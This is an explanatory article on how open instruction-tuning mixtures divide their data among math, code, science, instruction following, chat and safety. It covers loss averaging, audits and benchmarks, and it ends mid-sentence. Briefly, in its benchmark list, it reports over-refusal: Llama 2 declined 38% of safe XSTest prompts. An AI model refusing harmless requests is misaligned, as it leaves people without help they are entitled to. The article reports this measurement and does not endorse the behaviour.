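# Category balance in open instruction-tuning mixtures: how the shares of math, code, instruction-following, science and safety data shape models

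## What is an instruction-tuning mixture, and what does its balance mean?

An instruction-tuning mixture is a large collection of prompts with good answers, assembled from many smaller datasets. Developers train a language model on it so that the model behaves as an assistant. One dataset might hold math problems with worked solutions, another Python exercises, and another requests that the model should refuse. The balance of the mixture is how the training divides among these categories. In *Tülu 3*, the report on a fully open family of assistants from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) call getting the proportions right a key challenge of this kind of training. One can measure the proportions by number of examples or by amount of text, and the results can differ widely.

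### From raw text to assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes another open model family from the same institute, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The resulting model, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant.

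Many recent recipes then add midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant), typically with more code, math and instruction-formatted text than pretraining had. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens aimed at code, math and question answering, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning. So a model may have seen plenty of math and code, some of it already in question-and-answer form, before instruction tuning starts.

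Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the mixture to train a model to reproduce the given answer to each prompt. It takes much less compute than the base training that precedes it. The Tülu 3 mixture has 939,344 prompts, and training the 8-billion-parameter model on it took six hours on 32 GPUs. Base training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 GPUs.

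Preference tuning follows, on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it maximizes

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the frozen copy.

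The last stage in Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert and colleagues introduced. The model writes its own answer instead of copying a supplied one, and a program checks it, for example by comparing it with the known result of a math problem or by counting its paragraphs. The model receives a fixed reward only if the answer passes the check.

Pipelines from 2026 keep these parts but add to them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a large open model from Nvidia, describes SFT, then RLVR, then rounds of distillation in which more than ten specialist models score the main model's own answers. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts the distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning. Nvidia's reason for using specialists concerns balance. When one reinforcement-learning run covers so many kinds of task, each batch has only a few examples of each kind, which dilutes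 the signal for each.

### One example of each kind

A math example pairs a problem with a worked solution. In one from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution first finds that she baked 8 dozen cookies, then converts that to 96 and divides by 16 to get 6 each. A coding example usually describes a function, and the task is to write it. In one from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, which takes one line of Python.

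Precise instruction following means obeying constraints that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered with the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. "John Gamgee, London, England, 1876" is an acceptable answer. The program checks only the word limit, so it would also pass an answer with the wrong name.

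A science example might pose the problem of how many grams of carbon dioxide come from burning 10 grams of methane. The answer converts 10 grams to 0.625 moles of methane, which yield the same number of moles of carbon dioxide, and multiplies by 44, the grams in a mole of carbon dioxide, to get 27.5 grams. The arithmetic is about as hard as in the problem about Beth's cookies, but solving this one also requires knowing the reaction.

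Chat examples are open-ended conversations. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia took opening prompts from public chat logs, sampled several answers to each, kept the one a scoring model ranked highest, and used a language model to write the user's later messages. Some of the earlier replies in these conversations are deliberately mediocre, so the model trains only on the final reply.

Safety examples include refusals and other kinds of response. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which covers a smaller model in the same series, assigns each prompt a type of response: helpline information, a refusal with a brief explanation, or an answer to the harmless part of a request that ignores the malicious part. The data also include prompts meant to draw out over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that look risky.

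These answers vary widely in length, even more so since developers began including reasoning traces, the long step-by-step thinking before a final answer.

### The tests that recur

Most experiments on mixtures report the same handful of benchmarks.

- GSM8K is the set that Beth's cookies come from: 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing.
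- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) scores them by exact match on the final answer. Several open models of about 32 billion parameters now score above 90%.
- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a set of unit tests. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes, so a pass@10 score is more lenient than a pass@1 score.
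- IFEval, from Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts with 25 types of checkable instruction. The scoring rule matters: the same GPT-4 answers got 76.9% when every instruction in a prompt had to pass a strict check, and 85.4% when instructions counted singly under a looser one.
- IFBench is a newer and harder relative of IFEval with 58 types of constraint, by the count in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). In the Olmo 3 report's comparison, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5% on IFEval and 37.3% on IFBench.
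- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to resist web searches. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the reference points: 65% for experts in the field, 34% for skilled outsiders with web access, 25% for guessing. Many papers use only the hardest 198, called GPQA Diamond.
- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. It leans more on knowledge than on long reasoning.
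- AlpacaEval 2 measures chat. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is the win rate after a correction for length.
- XSTest measures over-refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe contrasts. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe ones.

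### What the training adds up

For a prompt $x$ whose answer has $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the SFT loss is

$$\ell = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right next token. Training lowers this number. The sum runs over the answer only, and the usual convention gives prompt tokens a weight of zero. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats that convention as one setting among many, and argues that ignoring the prompt may leave a model worse at understanding new ones.

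A model trains on batches of examples, so somebody has to decide how to combine their losses. Take two examples with $n_1$ and $n_2$ answer tokens and losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. There are two natural averages, which Lambert and colleagues set side by side:

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{n_1 + n_2} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1} + \frac{\ell_2}{n_2}\right)$$

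The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from reinforcement learning, and the same arithmetic applies here. One answer has 5 tokens and a total loss of 14, and the other has 10 tokens and a total loss of 19. The token average is 33/15 = 2.2, and the example average is (2.8 + 1.9)/2 = 2.35. Although these results are close, the longer answer has two thirds of the weight in the token average and half in the example average. In the example average, a token in the short answer therefore counts twice as much as a token in the long one.

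The same thing happens to whole categories. Suppose a mixture has 100 examples, 30 of them math, and the math answers run longer:

| | Examples | Tokens per answer | Answer tokens | Weight, token average | Weight, example average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 30 | 700 | 21,000 | 50% | 30% |
| Everything else | 70 | 300 | 21,000 | 50% | 70% |

Is this mixture 30% math or 50% math? Both, and a paper that gives one figure without its unit has left out something important. Now add reasoning traces, so that the math answers average 7,000 tokens. Math then has 210,000 of 231,000 answer tokens, about 91%, though nobody has added a single math problem. (Weight in the loss is only a rough guide to influence on the model, since tokens that the model already predicts well hardly change it.)

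Developers have sometimes switched from one average to the other by accident. When a batch does not fit in memory, software processes it in pieces and combines the results. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used library averaged within each piece first, which turned the token average into something closer to the example average, so a setting meant only to manage memory changed how much each example counted. They fixed this by summing the losses instead of averaging them and adjusting the learning rate to suit. Summing weights all tokens equally, and it generally did better on their early mixtures. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), which uses the same training software, also defends the sum, arguing that short examples should not have an outsized influence.

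In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found the fault still present in two popular training frameworks in April 2026. They trace it to pretraining code, where every piece holds the same number of tokens and the two averages are equal. Correcting only this fault raised their average score from 48.3 to 49.1, a difference within the spread of their three runs. But they trained only on math, and the fault could plausibly do more harm in a mixture of long solutions and one-line replies.

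Weighting every token equally may not be the right goal either. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that a single stage of SFT made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. Nvidia's team therefore trained first with the loss averaged over all tokens, to build up reasoning, and then with the loss averaged per conversation, which restored performance on short-output tasks while retaining the reasoning ability. For a model that answers questions about music, *MusTBench* (2026) gives every type of question in a batch the same total weight, however many examples or tokens it has, so a type's share of the data has almost no effect on its weight in training.

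### Share and amount

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define the share of category $i$ as $w_i = N_i / N$, where $N_i$ is the amount of data in the category, measured in tokens, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole mixture. The shares add up to 1. They can also be calculated from numbers of examples instead of tokens. Experiments on mixtures change the shares, the amounts and the total size in different combinations, so it is easy to misread a result if you forget which of them changed.

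The most common design is the removal experiment, in which researchers retrain a model without one category and see which scores change. Removal changes the amount of training as well as the shares. For example, the datasets that the Tülu 3 report lists under math make up about 36% of its prompts. Removing them all shortens the run by more than a third and raises the share of precise instruction following from 3.2% of the prompts to about 5%, with no added examples. If a chat score then drops, the cause could be the missing math data or the shorter training.

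Reweighting at a fixed budget avoids that problem because it changes only how the total is divided. *ADAPT* (2025) compares two standard ways to divide one token budget among 20 types of task. One gives each type about a twentieth of the tokens, and the other gives each type tokens in proportion to the data available for it. With a fixed budget, though, one category can gain tokens only if another loses them. Raising a category from 10% to 20% of a million tokens gives it 100,000 more and takes 100,000 from the rest, and either change might explain a difference in scores.

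A third design varies the amount of one category and holds the others constant. Li and colleagues started with 660,000 tokens each of general instructions, math and code, then cut one category at a time to a half or a third of that amount, or doubled or tripled it. This design best isolates the effect of a single category's amount, but it also changes the mixture's total size and every category's share.

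The amount of data in a category is also ambiguous, because repeating examples can make a small category larger. Lambert and colleagues repeated 24 prompts with handwritten answers to make 240 entries, which raised the category's share tenfold without adding variety.

Quality and order can also change while every share stays the same. A better model can rewrite the answers to the same problems, though this usually changes their length and therefore the token count. Developers can also shuffle the same examples thoroughly or present them one category at a time. Nvidia's team shuffles the data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* because it believes that going through the sources one by one would make training less stable.

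## What do the main open mixtures contain, and why so much math and code?

Math and code make up about half of the Tülu 3 mixture, two thirds of the mixture for Olmo 3's reasoning models, and nearly all of the data that Nvidia released with its Llama-Nemotron models in 2025. Science and instruction following together make up less than 5% of the Tülu 3 mixture and less than 5% of the Llama-Nemotron data. Other mixtures have very different proportions, and one has more science than math.

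The shares in the table below come from counts that developers publish for their own datasets. Lambert and colleagues give the number of prompts from each of Tülu 3's 19 sources. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes three reasoning models (Nano, Super and Ultra) and the 33 million examples used to train them, and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a later 12-billion-parameter model. Olmo 3 has one mixture for its Think models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer, and another for its Instruct models, which answer directly.

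| Share of examples (%) | Tülu 3 | Llama-Nemotron | Nemotron Nano 2 | Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 35.6 | 66.8 | 13.0 | 37.8 | 12.5 |
| Code | 15.1 | 30.6 | 9.6 | 29.5 | 15.3 |
| Science | 1.1 | 2.1 | 17.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Instruction following | 3.2 | 0.17 | – | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| Chat | 12.4 | 0.12 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 14.4 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
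| Multilingual | 10.6 | – | 43.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Tool use | – | – | 3.5 | – | 10.6 |
| Other | 10.1 | – | – | 0.2 | 26.3 |
| Total examples | 0.94 million | 33.0 million | 11.5 million | 2.27 million | 2.15 million |

A dash means the developers list no such category. "Other" in Tülu 3 is mostly FLAN, a compilation of older language-processing tasks. In Olmo 3 Instruct, it is mostly logic puzzles and similar problems that a program can check.

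Tülu 3's only science source is SciRIFF, whose 10,000 examples are about understanding scientific papers. If the mixture contains problems like the one about burning methane, they are in another category.

Nemotron Nano 2 is the clearest exception to the usual pattern, with more science examples (2 million) than math examples (1.5 million). Its multilingual examples are translations of the English data from every category, so they include additional science and math. Without them, science makes up 31% of the examples, math and chat 23% each, code 17% and tool use 6%.

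Math makes up 12.5% of the Olmo 3 Instruct mixture, about a third of its share in Tülu 3. The number of math examples fell much less, from 334,000 to 270,000, and every math dataset in the newer mixture was already in the older one. The share fell mainly because the rest of the mixture grew. The Allen Institute added 470,000 puzzles and other reasoning problems, and 228,000 examples of tool use, in which the model calls functions such as a web search. It also started the Instruct training from a Think model whose own SFT had included 1.5 million examples of math and code, so the 12.5% describes only the last round of SFT and is a poor guide to how much math the model has seen.

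### Labels and units

These figures depend on how developers label their data. Olmo 3's published tables include about 99,000 science prompts in both mixtures, but list them under math for the Think models and under science for the Instruct models. The table above counts them as science in both cases. If it used the Think models' headings, math would rise to 42% and science would fall to zero.

Math data often carries a broader STEM label. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists a collection of math proofs from Nvidia under the label "stem-sft". *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, traces the origins of the public datasets in its mixture. One of them, Logics-STEM, combines four earlier collections, including the math collection NuminaMath, so anyone judging it by its name would overestimate how much science it adds. Researchers can avoid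 this problem by tagging each example individually, but that takes more work.

In real mixtures too, a category's share can depend on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a very small model that runs on the user's device and was trained on 3.16 million examples containing 1.83 billion tokens. Code makes up about 31% of the mixture by either measure. Instruction following makes up 2.8% of the examples but only 1.3% of the tokens, because its examples average about 260 tokens, compared with 580 for the whole mixture.

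Nemotron Nano 2's mixture, where most answers include a reasoning trace, has about 80 billion tokens, or roughly 7,000 per example, twelve times the average in MNN-Pocket. Llama-Nemotron mixes answers with and without traces, so its example counts are especially hard to interpret. Of its 33 million examples, just under 4 million have a trace and cover math, code, science or chat. Science makes up 18% of those 4 million, against 2.1% of the whole release, because every science example has a trace and about nine in ten math examples lack one. Science therefore almost certainly makes up well over 2.1% of the release's text.

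Science datasets are not always large when measured in tokens, though. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* gives approximate counts of 50 billion tokens for one of Nvidia's competitive-programming datasets and half a billion for Nvidia's science dataset.

### Released data and training data

The data that developers release can also differ from the data that a model trains on. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues published both the pool of prompts they drew on and the mixture they used. The pool has 23.3 million prompts, of which 22 million come from one synthetic math dataset, OpenMathInstruct 2. They used 50,000 of these. Math is about 95% of the pool and 36% of the mixture, so an audit of the pool would greatly overstate the share of math in the training data.

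Nvidia's first count of the Llama-Nemotron data, in *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets*, comes to about 30 million examples. The 19.8 million math solutions all came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model, and have no reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1, which supplied the traces, wrote 1.2 million answers, and the counts for code, science and chat account for all of them, so the first release seems to have had no math with traces. The later paper counts 2.2 million such examples. Adding them raised math's share of the examples only from 65.5% to 66.8%, but probably raised its share of the tokens a good deal.

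According to *Llama-Nemotron*, Super and Ultra both trained on the full SFT dataset, but Super used an earlier version, which Nvidia blames for its weak score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Nvidia also used function-calling data, which has no row in the published breakdown.

Nvidia trained Nano, the smallest of the three, on a different mix of data that changed between stages, so no single set of percentages describes it. Training began with four passes through math, code and science data with reasoning traces. Nvidia then mixed in answers without traces, and finished with a smaller blend of chat, instruction-following and tool-calling data.

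Nemotron Nano 2 was also trained in several stages. After the first, which used the whole dataset, the model had become worse at calling tools. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* attributes this to joining many examples into sequences of about 128,000 tokens. The team then added a second stage that repeated all 400,000 tool-calling examples without joining them, along with a sample of the other data. Tool use therefore got more training than its 3.5% share suggests.

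For some models, the public data are incomplete. On its model card for Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia describes the released data as "major portions" of the fine-tuning corpus. That is far more than most developers release, but it is not enough to calculate the exact category shares.

### Answers that are easy to check

Math data is easy to produce in bulk because a solution's final answer is easy to compare with a known one. Nvidia's team built the math data for Llama-Nemotron from problems on the Art of Problem Solving forums, discarding proofs, multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no questions. A language model extracted the final answer from each discussion. DeepSeek-R1 then generated 16 solutions to each problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 64. The team used another model to check whether each solution reached the expected answer, and deleted those that did not.

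One problem can become dozens of training examples this way, without a human writing anything. Nvidia says the 19.8 million solutions cover about a million distinct problems. Those solutions, which came from one small model, make up 60% of the Llama-Nemotron release, so its large math share mostly reflects many answers to the same problems. Similarly, 28,904 competitive programming questions became about 488,000 Python examples with reasoning traces.

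These checks don't guarantee that a solution is correct. When the forum discussion supplied no final answer, the team treated the most common answer among the generated solutions as correct. For code, the process that *Llama-Nemotron* describes confirms that the program has valid syntax, but not that it solves the problem. For most of Olmo 3's code, the Allen Institute ran generated solutions against test cases and kept those that passed.

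Easy checking cannot be the whole explanation for the large share of math and code, because precise instruction following is checkable by definition and also easy to generate. Lambert and colleagues wrote 33 example instructions by hand and used GPT-4o to turn them into 29,980 examples. They could presumably have made ten times as many. The Allen Institute later made 359,000 instruction-following examples for Olmo 3 Think, each with an answer that passed an automatic check.

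Instruction-following makes up a small share of Tülu 3's SFT data partly because the team reserved another 65,530 instruction-following prompts for preference tuning and RLVR. Nemotron Nano 2 lists no instruction-following category in its SFT data, but its developers used reinforcement learning on 16,000 prompts with added IFEval-style constraints. A low share in SFT can mean that developers neglected a skill or that they planned to teach it later.

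### Supply and licences

Math data is also plentiful, but Tülu 3's developers used only 0.2% of OpenMathInstruct 2 and created about 220,000 math examples of their own, which make up two thirds of their math data. To create these, they gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a problem to suit each one. They did this to get variety, because a model given the same request repeatedly tends to produce the same few kinds of problem.

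Plentiful data made a large math share possible but did not determine it. The developers report that they first trained models specialized in math to see how high the math scores could go, then adjusted the mixture to bring the general model closer to that level. Aiming for that level naturally favors a larger math share.

Developers also had evidence that more code data improves coding scores. When Nvidia's team increased its coding set from 25,000 to 736,000 examples, coding scores kept improving without leveling off. The largest gains came from adding harder problems. This gives teams that want higher coding scores a reason to add more code. It does not establish that code should have a larger share of a general mixture, because the result concerns the amount of code data and covers only coding scores.

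Chat data is legally harder to use because real conversations belong to the people who had them. The best-known early collection, ShareGPT, contains chats that users had posted online without agreeing to their use in training. Lambert and colleagues excluded ShareGPT, removed the part of the UltraFeedback dataset that came from it, and rejected the HelpSteer2 dataset because its prompts also drew on ShareGPT.

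Legal concerns probably did not limit the chat data in Tülu 3 very much. The team had 241,307 conversations from WildChat, a collection it considered legally sound, but used only 100,000. It also used only 7,132 of 88,838 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection by volunteers. If a shortage of chat data had been the main constraint, the team would probably have used more of both. Developers also differed on which sources they were willing to use. Nvidia used prompts from ShareGPT in Llama-Nemotron and from HelpSteer2 in Nemotron Nano 2.

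Licences also restrict other kinds of data. The Tülu 3 team passed over some math datasets for that reason, and *Rufus-Air* lists a collection of answers from the model AM-Thinking-v1 that is available for research use only.

By 2026 chat data was no longer scarce. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on another Nvidia model, describes 9.5 million chat examples with reasoning traces, compared with 2.7 million in science, whereas Llama-Nemotron had fewer than 40,000 chat examples of any kind. Much of the new data pairs prompts from public chat logs with answers by an open model, so the developers needed permission for the prompts but could generate as many answers as they liked.

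### What the developers measure

The choice of benchmarks probably explains more of the emphasis on math and code than licences do. While developing Tülu 3, the team tracked an unweighted average of 12 scores. Four of them are for math or code: GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and HumanEval+, which tests solutions to the HumanEval problems more strictly. Only IFEval measures precise instruction following. GPQA, the hard science test, was in a separate group of benchmarks whose scores the team did not look at until development was over.

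If a change to the mixture raises each of the four math and code scores by six points and lowers IFEval by six, the average rises by 1.5 points and the change looks like an improvement. A loss in difficult science reasoning might hardly affect the average, because no benchmark in it measures that skill directly (MMLU mostly tests knowledge). Teams also look at individual scores, so they don't necessarily adopt every change that raises the average.

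Other developers' tests also give math and code a large share. Seven of the 17 scores in the main results for Olmo 3 Think are for math or code. The Llama-Nemotron team used a subset of its five reasoning benchmarks to choose which version of each model to keep. Four of the five test math or code, and the fifth is GPQA Diamond.

This evidence is circumstantial, since a lab that cares about math will both collect math data and choose math tests. In one case, though, a benchmark clearly influenced the mixture, in favor of science. Early versions of the Llama-Nemotron Nano model did badly on chemistry questions, which are a major part of GPQA Diamond. Nvidia's team increased the weight of chemistry examples in the mixture, and the GPQA score went up. Developers are unlikely to make this kind of correction for a category that has no benchmark.

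Shares also persist because developers reuse one another's data. All the math in Olmo 3 Instruct comes from datasets that Tülu 3 used, in almost identical amounts. Much of the math and code in Olmo 3 Think comes from OpenThoughts3, a public reasoning collection that Logics-STEM also includes. Several mixtures have a large math share, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the developers did not all arrive at it independently.

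### The growth of tool use

Tool-use data has grown quickly. Tülu 3 has no tool-use category, while Nemotron Nano 2 has 400,000 examples and Olmo 3 Instruct has 228,000. Most of the Olmo examples are simulations in which language models play the user, the tools and the assistant. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia increased the share of agentic data, in which the model uses tools to work through a task in several steps. Within that data, customer-service conversations with tools grew from 15,588 examples in 5 subject areas to 279,116 in 838.

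The method resembles the one for math. The team uses language models to generate a company's policies, its software tools and a customer with a problem, then to simulate 16 conversations about that problem. A judge model labels each conversation a success or a failure. The team keeps only the scenarios that produced both, and trains on successful conversations from them. Unlike math problems, these conversations have no single right answer to check against, so the quality of the data depends on the judge.

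Nvidia produced financial questions in much the same way. It started with 565 questions that experts had written about company filings, then substituted other companies and years and rephrased the results to get 366,243 question-and-answer pairs. Math and code examples are no longer much easier to produce than others, even if checking their answers is still more reliable.

Some recent mixtures differ greatly from the Tülu 3 pattern. In the SFT data that *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, agentic coding without reasoning traces makes up about 30% of the tokens, a component with reasoning traces another 45%, and math about 3%. The team still preferred checkable answers and kept only math problems with numerical ones. *OctoLong* (2026), which concerns models that handle very long inputs, uses more examples from a science dataset (315,342) and an agentic one (290,815) than from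 a version of NuminaMath (259,595).

Agentic data have also spread to earlier stages of training. Before SFT, the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is midtrained on 65.4 billion tokens of software-engineering material, including code repositories, build logs and records of agents at work.

The older categories fit such data poorly. An example in which a model searches a repository, edits a file and runs the tests could count as code or as tool use. *Nemotron 3 Super* includes 84,864 examples of work in a text terminal, and nearly 16,000 of them began as ordinary math and code problems. When the share of code or math appears to fall from one mixture to the next, some of the same problems may just be counted under another category.

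## How can one tell whether a mixture is out of balance?

An audit can establish what a mixture contains, but calling the mixture unbalanced also requires a standard to compare it with. At least four standards are plausible: equal shares for all categories, the requests people actually make, test scores, and the benefit of adding a little more of each category. These standards lead to different conclusions about Tülu 3, even about whether it has too much code.

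A thorough auditor counts examples by source, has a language model tag each example, counts tokens as well as examples, groups similar examples, and reads a sample by hand.

### Sources and tags

Counting examples by source takes minutes, but the headings can be misleading, as they were for Olmo 3's science prompts. *Fixing It in Post*, a June 2025 paper from the Technical University of Munich and IBM, audits Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, a mixture of about 1.1 million examples that Hugging Face built for its small SmolLM2 models. The paper's breakdown by source puts 21.5% of Tülu 3 under math and another 13.8% under "reasoning". Every dataset under reasoning is a math dataset, so a reader who looked only at the math heading would miss about two fifths of the math. SmolTalk's largest heading, "general", holds 57.6% of its examples. These include a set of coding exercises and some 408,000 synthetic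 conversations covering math, code and creative tasks.

The team tagged each example with Magpie, a framework that can generate training examples and label existing ones, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge. The judge assigns each conversation one main task from a list of 12. It can list other tasks in a second field, but only the main one counts toward the shares. Magpie originally used only the first exchange, so the team rewrote its prompts to include the whole conversation. The team also wrote software to recover labels with faulty formatting, which reduced errors by up to 15%.

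The shares below combine the paper's separate figures for single-turn examples (one prompt and one answer) and multi-turn ones.

| Main task (% of tagged examples) | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 36 | 23 |
| Information seeking | 25 | 21 |
| Coding and debugging | 15 | 13 |
| Creative writing | 6 | 6 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 3 |
| Advice seeking | 3 | 6 |
| Data analysis | 2 | 4 |
| Role playing | 2 | 3 |
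| Editing | 1 | 11 |
| Brainstorming | 1 | 6 |
| Planning | 1 | 4 |
| Others | 3 | 0 |

For Tülu 3, the tags add little to a careful count by source, which puts math at 35%. They add more for SmolTalk, where the two math datasets make up 14% of the examples but the tags put math at 23%. At least 85,000 math examples must therefore come from datasets that were not classified as math. Going by source headings alone, the paper describes SmolTalk as short of math and code, at 4.6% and 7.1%. The tags give about five times that share for math and roughly twice that share for code.

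The two mixtures differ even more in how many turns their conversations have. About 95% of Tülu 3 is single-turn, while 70% of SmolTalk is multi-turn. In Tülu 3 only 0.5% of the math examples have a follow-up question, compared with 32% in SmolTalk. Two mixtures with the same share of math could therefore give a model very different amounts of practice at explaining a solution to someone who is still confused.

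Tagging failed on less than 3% of Tülu 3 and about 2% of SmolTalk, but the failures were not spread evenly. Compared with the developers' own counts, the tagged data was missing 9% of the examples in the multilingual collection Aya and 12% of those in the math collection NuminaMath-TIR. These losses are too small to change the table, but an auditor interested in a small category should check that category's failure rate rather than rely on the average.

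The judge also rated how clear each prompt was, and these ratings depend heavily on the task. It rated 96% of Tülu 3's math prompts excellent, but only 26% of the requests for advice and 24% of the brainstorming prompts. Keeping only the excellent prompts would unintentionally raise math from 36% of Tülu 3 to about 55%. The team had a milder form of this problem when it used the ratings to build a smaller mixture, TuluTalk, and had to put some examples back. The ratings also depend on the judge. On the same 30,000 examples from each mixture, Qwen2-72B rated far more prompts excellent than Llama did.

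### What the tags leave out

None of the 12 classes is for science, precise instruction following or safety. The problem about burning methane could go under math, reasoning or information seeking, and the judge has to pick one. *Fixing It in Post* describes Tülu 3 as having a strong STEM bias, but the tags behind that description are mainly math and code. They don't show how much chemistry or physics the mixture contains.

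The tagger also puts instruction-following examples in other categories. For example, it labels a request for a story in exactly three paragraphs as creative writing. In sources known to contain instruction-following tasks, the team found many of the examples under advice seeking, information seeking, creative writing and reasoning. Tülu 3's one source dedicated to instruction following has 29,938 tagged examples, and deleting them all would hardly change the shares in the table.

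Safety is labeled by a separate model, Llama Guard 2, which marks 97.4% of Tülu 3 as safe, even though 11.8% of the mixture, about 111,000 prompts, comes from safety datasets. Both figures can be right because Llama Guard detects harmful content, and a polite refusal contains none. The examples it flagged included medical advice and a request for help building a casino game. SmolTalk scores 99.1%, so this label barely distinguishes the two mixtures. Yet the only SmolTalk source that the paper classes as safety is Smol-Constraints, which, judging by its name, has more to do with constraints on answers than with refusals.

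The language labels are harder to explain. In Tülu 3, 95.4% of the tagged examples are labelled English, though 10% come from Aya, a multilingual collection. For both figures to be right, more than half of the Aya examples would have to be in English. Some may well be, but a tagging error seems at least as likely. In SmolTalk, 0.4% of the examples are labelled "LA", and many of those are arithmetic problems with no words, such as "24 x 17 + 673 - 36.7 = ?".

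Most of these gaps are easy to fix. The tagging prompt is a list of classes with a short definition of each, so adding "requires a refusal" or "has a checkable constraint" takes one line. Letting classes overlap is harder. An example can be both creative writing and precise instruction following, and a scheme with one main tag per example will always undercount whichever is less obvious to the judge.

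### Tokens

Li and colleagues measured Tülu 3 in tokens, leaving out the multilingual data, the repeated handwritten prompts and anything longer than 4,096 tokens. To make the example counts comparable, the first column below uses the developers' counts without the multilingual and handwritten data. The match is still approximate because Li and colleagues also removed non-English conversations from the other sources.

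| Category | Share of examples (%) | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 39.8 | 57.8 |
| Code | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| General chat | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| Safety | 13.2 | 4.7 |
| Knowledge recall | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The main text of their paper rounds the math figure to "around 50%". Either way, math has at least half of the tokens, while safety has about an eighth of the examples but less than a twentieth of the tokens. When Li and colleagues drew the same number of examples from each category, math supplied 24% of the tokens and safety 6%, so the average math example is about four times as long as the average safety example. Tülu 3's training gives every token equal weight, so the token shares in the second column are the better guide to what the model trained on. Putting the multilingual data back would lower all these shares somewhat.

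*Fixing It in Post* lists WildGuardMix, a safety source, among the datasets in Tülu 3 with the longest examples, which does not fit the pattern. Perhaps it has a few very long examples that the 4,096-token limit removed. Or the prompts may be long and the refusals short, in which case the examples are long only if one counts the prompts. Since training usually ignores the loss on prompts, an audit should count prompt and answer tokens separately.

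### Coverage and balance as numbers

Some researchers have tried to summarize a mixture's balance in one or two numbers. *CDT* (Mo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) labels each instruction by the kind of thinking it needs, its subject and its task. With 18 kinds of thinking (adapted from a psychological theory of human abilities), 33 subjects and 16 tasks, there are 9,504 possible combinations. Chemistry and physics are separate subjects, so the methane problem would count as science, but the scheme has no label for checkable constraints.

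If $F$ is the set of all possible combinations, $T$ the set that occurs in a dataset, and $p(t)$ the fraction of examples with combination $t$, the two measures are

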